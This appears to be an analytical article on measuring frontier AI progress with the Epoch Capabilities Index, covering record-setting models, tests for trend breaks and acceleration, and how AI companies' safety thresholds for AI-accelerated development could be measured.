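| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.10 | no | 1.42 | no |
| GPT-4o | 1.19 | no | 2.61 | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.20 | no | 1.20 | no |
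| o1-mini | 6.64 | yes | 7.84 | yes |
| o1 | 6.03 | yes | 6.03 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.96 | no | 1.96 | no |
| o3 | 2.43 | yes | 4.39 | yes |
| o3-pro | 0.45 | no | 0.45 | no |
| GPT-5 | 2.49 | yes | 2.94 | yes |
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.29 | no | 0.29 | no |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.77 | yes | 3.06 | yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.01 | yes | 2.01 | yes |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.15 | no | 1.15 | no |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2.33 | yes | 3.48 | yes |
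| GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.16 | yes | 3.16 | yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.77 | no | 0.77 | no |

Eight of the 17 records qualify as δ-records, and their steps account for 77% of the total rise. The Ladder accepts nine, and its last accepted score includes 98% of the rise. The Ladder is therefore better for following the level of the record, but it can lag by up to 2 points, or about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

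Neither method reliably identifies which models made real advances. The Ladder accepts GPT-5.2 Pro by a margin of only a hundredth of a point. If that model had scored slightly lower, the Ladder would have accepted GPT-5.3 Codex instead. GPT-5 counts as a δ-record on the September 2026 scores but not on the earlier ones, where its step was 1.3 points.

Blum and Hardt also describe a version that sets its own margin. It compares two submissions question by question and requires a gain of at least one standard error of the difference. This works well when the leading submissions often get the same questions wrong, since their shared errors cancel. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the top ten changed only slightly. The method is less effective if one participant has many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number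 of test questions needed to keep the error below a given level grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company with 27 private versions has a similar advantage.

### Resampling the whole staircase

A fixed margin treats every step as equally uncertain, which the ECI intervals show is wrong. A more complete method is bootstrapping, which repeats the whole analysis on randomly resampled data:

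1. Draw a new set of benchmark results at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats.
2. Estimate every model's score again from that set.
3. Find the records and steps in the new scores.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times and count how often each record appears.

A model might then hold a record in 95% of the samples or in only 60%, instead of either holding it or not. Bootstrapping also captures much of the correlation between models, because each sample rescores all of them together. Epoch uses 500 such samples to estimate the uncertainty of its trend rate, and identifies the frontier separately in each one. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab does something similar with its index, recalculating the running maximum for each plausible set of abilities.

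Resampling measures uncertainty but doesn't remove the upward bias. Each sample adds new random variation to scores that already contain error, and the running maximum again selects the highest. The average resampled staircase therefore tends to be higher than the published one, which is already too high, and the gap between them gives a rough estimate of the bias. Resampling also can't detect errors that are the same in every sample, such as a wrong release date or a benchmark whose answers leaked into the training data.

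## Telling a break in the trend from an ordinary step

When a model tops the chart, people may claim that it is better than the previous leader, that its lead is unusually large for the time since the last record, or that AI progress has sped up. These claims need different evidence. The first requires only that the gain exceed the measurement error, although most ECI records fail even that test. The second requires that the gain exceed what the earlier trend would have produced over the same period. The third requires results from later models, so nobody can establish it on the day of a release.

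A large step and a change of pace don't always occur together. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of sudden advances in technology, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive. The land speed record had no jump of more than ten years when measured against a single linear trend, but soon after the first jet-powered car, its growth rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year. Superconductors had both a large step and a change of pace, as a material from 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in maximum working temperature, and yearly progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvins.

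### How many months early a step came

The survey measured each advance by how early it came. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that improved by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of earlier progress. Only five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years early. In general,

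time ahead = step / earlier rate − wait

Subtracting the wait means that a long pause followed by all the missing progress at once doesn't count as a jump.

OpenAI's o1-mini raised the ECI record by 6.64 points 84 days after the previous record, and o1 raised it by another 6.03 points 96 days later. The table compares both steps with four possible baselines. Two are average rates between a pair of records, which is how AI Impacts calculates past progress. The other two are trend rates Epoch AI fitted to non-reasoning and reasoning models.

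| Baseline | Points per year | o1-mini's step, in months of progress | o1-mini, months ahead | o1, months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 26.6 | 23.8 | 21.0 |
| Non-reasoning models | 6 | 13.3 | 10.5 | 8.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Reasoning models | 14 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

The same step can be three months early or two years early, depending on the baseline rate. The scores of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus differ by a third of a point, but starting the baseline at Claude 3 Opus leaves out GPT-4's 352-day lead and almost quadruples the earlier rate. The rate of 14 points a year comes from later models and o1-mini itself, so it shows how large the step looks by today's standards, not how surprising it was in September 2024.

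The size of a jump in a historical trend also depends on the curve one expects. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster. AI Impacts found 88 advances that were at least ten years early in 38 trends, which it had chosen partly because they seemed likely to contain jumps. It judged only 20 of the 88 to be clear departures from an established trend.

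No step on the ECI comes close to the ten-year mark. At 6 points a year, a ten-year jump would take more than 60 points, and the record rose by only about 48 from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. Even AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the boom in deep learning, was less than ten years ahead on the contest's error rate. So a step can be very important in AI without qualifying as a jump in that survey.

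An analyst also has to decide when to adopt a faster baseline. AI Impacts generally waits for two large steps in a row. On the ECI, that rule would set the new baseline at 26 points a year, the rate between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next record after o1, came two and a half months later than that rate predicts, although its gain was close to the average step. Two large steps are enough to suggest that the old rate is too low, but they give a poor estimate of the new one.

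The scatter of all models gives a baseline that depends less on any single record. The 90th-percentile ECI score rose by about 15 points between 2023 and 2024. At that rate, o1-mini was two and a half months ahead of the trend. Part of that rise may come from changes in which models the dataset includes, so the underlying rate could be slower and o1-mini's lead longer.

The months that each record gains on the trend add up, so a series of steps can reveal a change of pace that no single step would. No step from o1 to Claude Fable 5 was larger than 3.2 points, but together the steps raised the record by 19.8 points in under 18 months. At 6 points a year, that rise would have taken 40 months.

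### The expected range for the next record

Counting months doesn't show how much records normally vary around the trend. A prediction interval does, by giving the range in which the next record should fall with a stated probability. Epoch AI constructs its 90% intervals in three steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the record-setting models in each of its 500 resampled versions of the index.
2. Around each line, place a bell-shaped distribution whose width reflects how far the records scatter from that line.
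3. Average the 500 distributions and take the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

If a is the height of a line at the starting date, b its slope and s the standard deviation of the records around it, the probability that the next record at time t scores below x is

P(x, t) = average over 500 samples of F((x − a − bt) / s)

F is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t-distribution. Its tails are heavier than a normal distribution's, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the scatter from only a few records.

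The next table compares four record scores with the trend line that came before them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after the last model in the September dataset, so their ranges are true forecasts.

| Model | Trend used | Expected score | 90% range | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Non-reasoning | 132.6 | 127.3 to 137.7 | 136.6 |
| o1 | Non-reasoning | 134.3 | 129.0 to 139.2 | 142.7 |
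| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Reasoning | 167.9 | 164.4 to 173.9 | 174 |

By this test, o1-mini was high but not exceptional, while o1 clearly departed from the non-reasoning trend. Its score was 3.5 points above the top of the expected range, and even the bottom of its 90% interval, 140.9, is above that range. A small excess would mean little, because about one ordinary record in twenty should exceed the top of its range by chance.

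However, nobody could have drawn that non-reasoning line when o1-mini was released, because five of its ten models came out later, the last being GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A line through the five earlier records rises by only 2.3 points a year, and a standard 90% prediction interval around it runs from about 126 to 133 on o1-mini's release date. That interval is too narrow because it ignores errors in the scores, but its top would have to be almost four points higher to include o1-mini. Given the evidence available in September 2024, o1-mini was probably a surprise.

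One large step can make the next look more ordinary. After adding o1-mini to the fit, an analyst would have been less surprised by o1. The extra record steepens the line, and it also widens the range because it lies far from the other records. By the same rough method, the top of the range for o1 is about 142, only one point below its score.

The conclusion about Claude Fable 5.2 is less certain because its score comes from a later version of the index than the one used for its expected range. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 between two versions. If the same change added three points to Fable 5.2's score, its score on the older scale would be 171, well inside the range.

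However, the range is wide mainly because the 500 samples differ in scale. The published scores of the 13 records behind the reasoning trend have a standard deviation of only 1.2 points around the trend line, and none is more than 2.2 points from it. Fable 5.2 is 6.1 points above the line, or about 3 after the adjustment. This is probably the largest departure since the trend began, and puts the model three to five months ahead of the line, but one such model isn't enough to establish a faster trend.

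Epoch's range also leaves out some of the uncertainty in extending a line that rests on 13 records. The textbook formula for a prediction interval multiplies s by

√(1 + 1/n + (t − mean date)² / sum of squared distances from the mean date)

For a forecast to November 2026, this comes to 1.22, so the part of the range that reflects ordinary scatter should be about 22% wider. Fable 5.2 would then fall just inside the range, even without adjusting its score.

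Models that didn't set records can help rule out a fluke. o1-preview, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-mini, scored 135.8, so the high score was not unique to one model. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 in November, which makes it less likely that Fable 5.2's score was luck. But a second high score can't rule out a change in the scale, because that would raise both scores.

### Whether the pace has changed

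A simple way to look for a change of pace is to fit a line with one bend and compare the slopes before and after the bend. Epoch AI did this for 17 records on an earlier version of the ECI that included models from before 2023. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards. The bent line's AIC was 5.2 lower (better) than a single straight line's, although a correction for the small sample would roughly halve that difference.

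The date of the bend is much less certain than the change in slope. Epoch's 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the bend. Even the latest date is before o1-mini was released. The method may place the bend too early, because the two halves of the line have to meet. The line can't jump, so it has to steepen before a sudden step to reach the higher scores after it.

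Comparing slopes also produces many false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated models whose abilities they controlled. It detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months under moderate noise. But when the pace hadn't changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some conditions. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method never missed one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation.

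A stricter test is whether a curve that includes an acceleration predicts later scores better than one that doesn't. Epoch AI compared eight curves this way in its April 2026 study.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | can change once, with a jump |
| Piecewise line | a line with at most one break | can change once |
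| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | rises |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at time t₀ |

The researchers fitted each curve to the first few data points, predicted the later ones and measured the error. They repeated this, adding one data point at a time, until they reached the end of the data. Their main measure was the error over the next six months, a period chosen in advance. They also removed individual models or blocks of days to see whether a different curve would then rank first.

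They applied this to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks and an index from the second version of WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The reasoning split performed best on those three, with a one-time jump and then progress two to three times as fast. On the ECI lines from September 2026, the jump was about 4.7 points at the time of o1-mini, and the slope then rose from 6.4 to 14.2 points a year.

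WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests that the test may not reward what reasoning models learned to do, because it allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change harder to detect. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on mathematics and programming. Those fields suit the training that companies used for reasoning models because computers can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

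The study also can't establish the exact shape of the acceleration. Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the reasoning split, and they have very different implications for the future. The split has an advantage over the other curves because it uses each model's type as well as its date, and the researchers chose those types after reasoning models had proved successful. The study can't isolate the cause either, because companies began using more computing power to answer questions and more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, at around the same time.

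The size of the speed-up on the ECI depends on whether OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, are counted. With them, the record rose by 3.0 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 16.5 points a year to Claude Fable 5, a more than fivefold increase in pace. Without them, the best score rose by 11.1 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by the same 16.5, an increase of about half.

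GPT-4's rivals were catching up, which is probably easier than making a new advance, so their rapid progress doesn't mean the frontier was moving as fast. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from starting the record at an exceptional model. Epoch reduced this problem by adding GPT-3.5, from March 2022, to its ECI data.

### Safety rules that depend on the trend

The choice of baseline also matters because AI companies have promised extra safety measures if AI begins to speed up its own development. OpenAI's threshold is one model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is twice the rate of progress expected without significant help from AI, if automation is a plausible cause of the speedup. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number.

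Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose one measurable rule for all three. A company would cross the threshold if its models improved at least five times as fast as a baseline trend over at least three months. They suggest using the ECI and comparing each new model with one of the company's earlier bests:

speed-up = (new score − earlier score) / (time between the two models × baseline rate)

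The three-month period is meant to match Anthropic's threshold. A company that doubles its pace for a year makes one extra year's worth of ordinary progress. At five times the normal pace, it gains four extra months of progress each month, so it makes the same extra progress in three months.

The match holds only for those exact speeds and periods. A company that progressed at three times the normal pace for a year would make two extra years of progress. That is twice as much as Anthropic's threshold requires, but the company would not have reached the fivefold rate.

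The baseline has to come from a fixed period. If it kept including new models, steady acceleration would raise the baseline, and the company might never cross the threshold. Anterola and colleagues suggest either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. They propose fitting a separate trend for each company, but mention an industry-wide trend as an alternative. The table applies the 2024 option to the September ECI data, using lines through each company's records.

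| Baseline for 2024 | Records used | Points per year | Gain needed in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 22.0 | 27.5 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 12.1 | 15.1 |
| Google | 3 | 14.0 | 17.5 |
| All developers | 6 | 21.0 | 26.3 |

With company-specific baselines, a company that progressed slowly in 2024 would face a much stricter limit. If Anthropic and OpenAI both gained 20 points in three months, only Anthropic would exceed its limit. An industry-wide baseline treats companies equally, but it raises the limit to 26 points, which is more than the record rose in the 18 months from o1 to Claude Fable 5.

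OpenAI's baseline is high because 2024 includes o1-mini and o1. Without them, its rate for that year would be 3.8 points, and a gain of 4.7 points in three months would cross the threshold. o1-mini would then have crossed it, because its gain over the four months since GPT-4o would be a speed-up of 6.2, compared with only 1.1 on the full-year baseline. Once a baseline period includes a jump, another jump of the same size no longer stands out.

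Claude Fable 5.2 is far from the threshold on either baseline. It scored about 11.5 points more than Claude Fable 5 did five months earlier, a rate of improvement 2.3 times Anthropic's 2024 rate and 1.3 times the industry's. The change of index version also affects this comparison. A separate baseline for each company can also indicate a break in the trend when a company is only catching up. An industry-wide baseline better shows whether a company is improving unusually fast for the field.

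Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date models by when they became available inside the company, since a company could delay a release to make its progress look slower. This date is often secret, so they expect that outside auditors may need access to it.

Anthropic already uses a similar measure. For its Claude Mythos Preview system card, published on 7 April 2026, it built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted a line with one bend to its record-setting models, placing the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The slope after the bend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. Anthropic's own threshold uses a doubling of the pace, so moving the bend by a model or two could change whether the result reaches that rate.

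Anterola and colleagues read the scores off Anthropic's chart and applied their rule to the same model. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's score rose by 16 points in 134 days, 2.66 times the rate from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The speed-up was 3.29 when measured from Claude Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, and both figures are well below five.

Anthropic concluded that its progress had sped up but that AI had not doubled the pace. Staff attributed the main gains to human research without significant help from AI, though Anthropic said it couldn't publish the details. In a survey, its technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them around four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because research also needs computing power. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold,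 but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Anterola and colleagues argue that a sharp acceleration could justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because the risks from misuse would also grow faster. Their rule would be easier for outsiders to check than Anthropic's, since it doesn't depend on confidential interviews. But both rules measure how quickly a company built its latest model, not how much that model will speed up development of the next one.

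Anthropic's next release after Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7, gave a first indication of whether the trend had broken. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the trend from before Mythos Preview, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At that trend's rate of 13.6 points a year, those leads equal about one month and five months of progress. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't enter the slope calculation, and only a chart of all Anthropic's models would show how close it was to the old trend.
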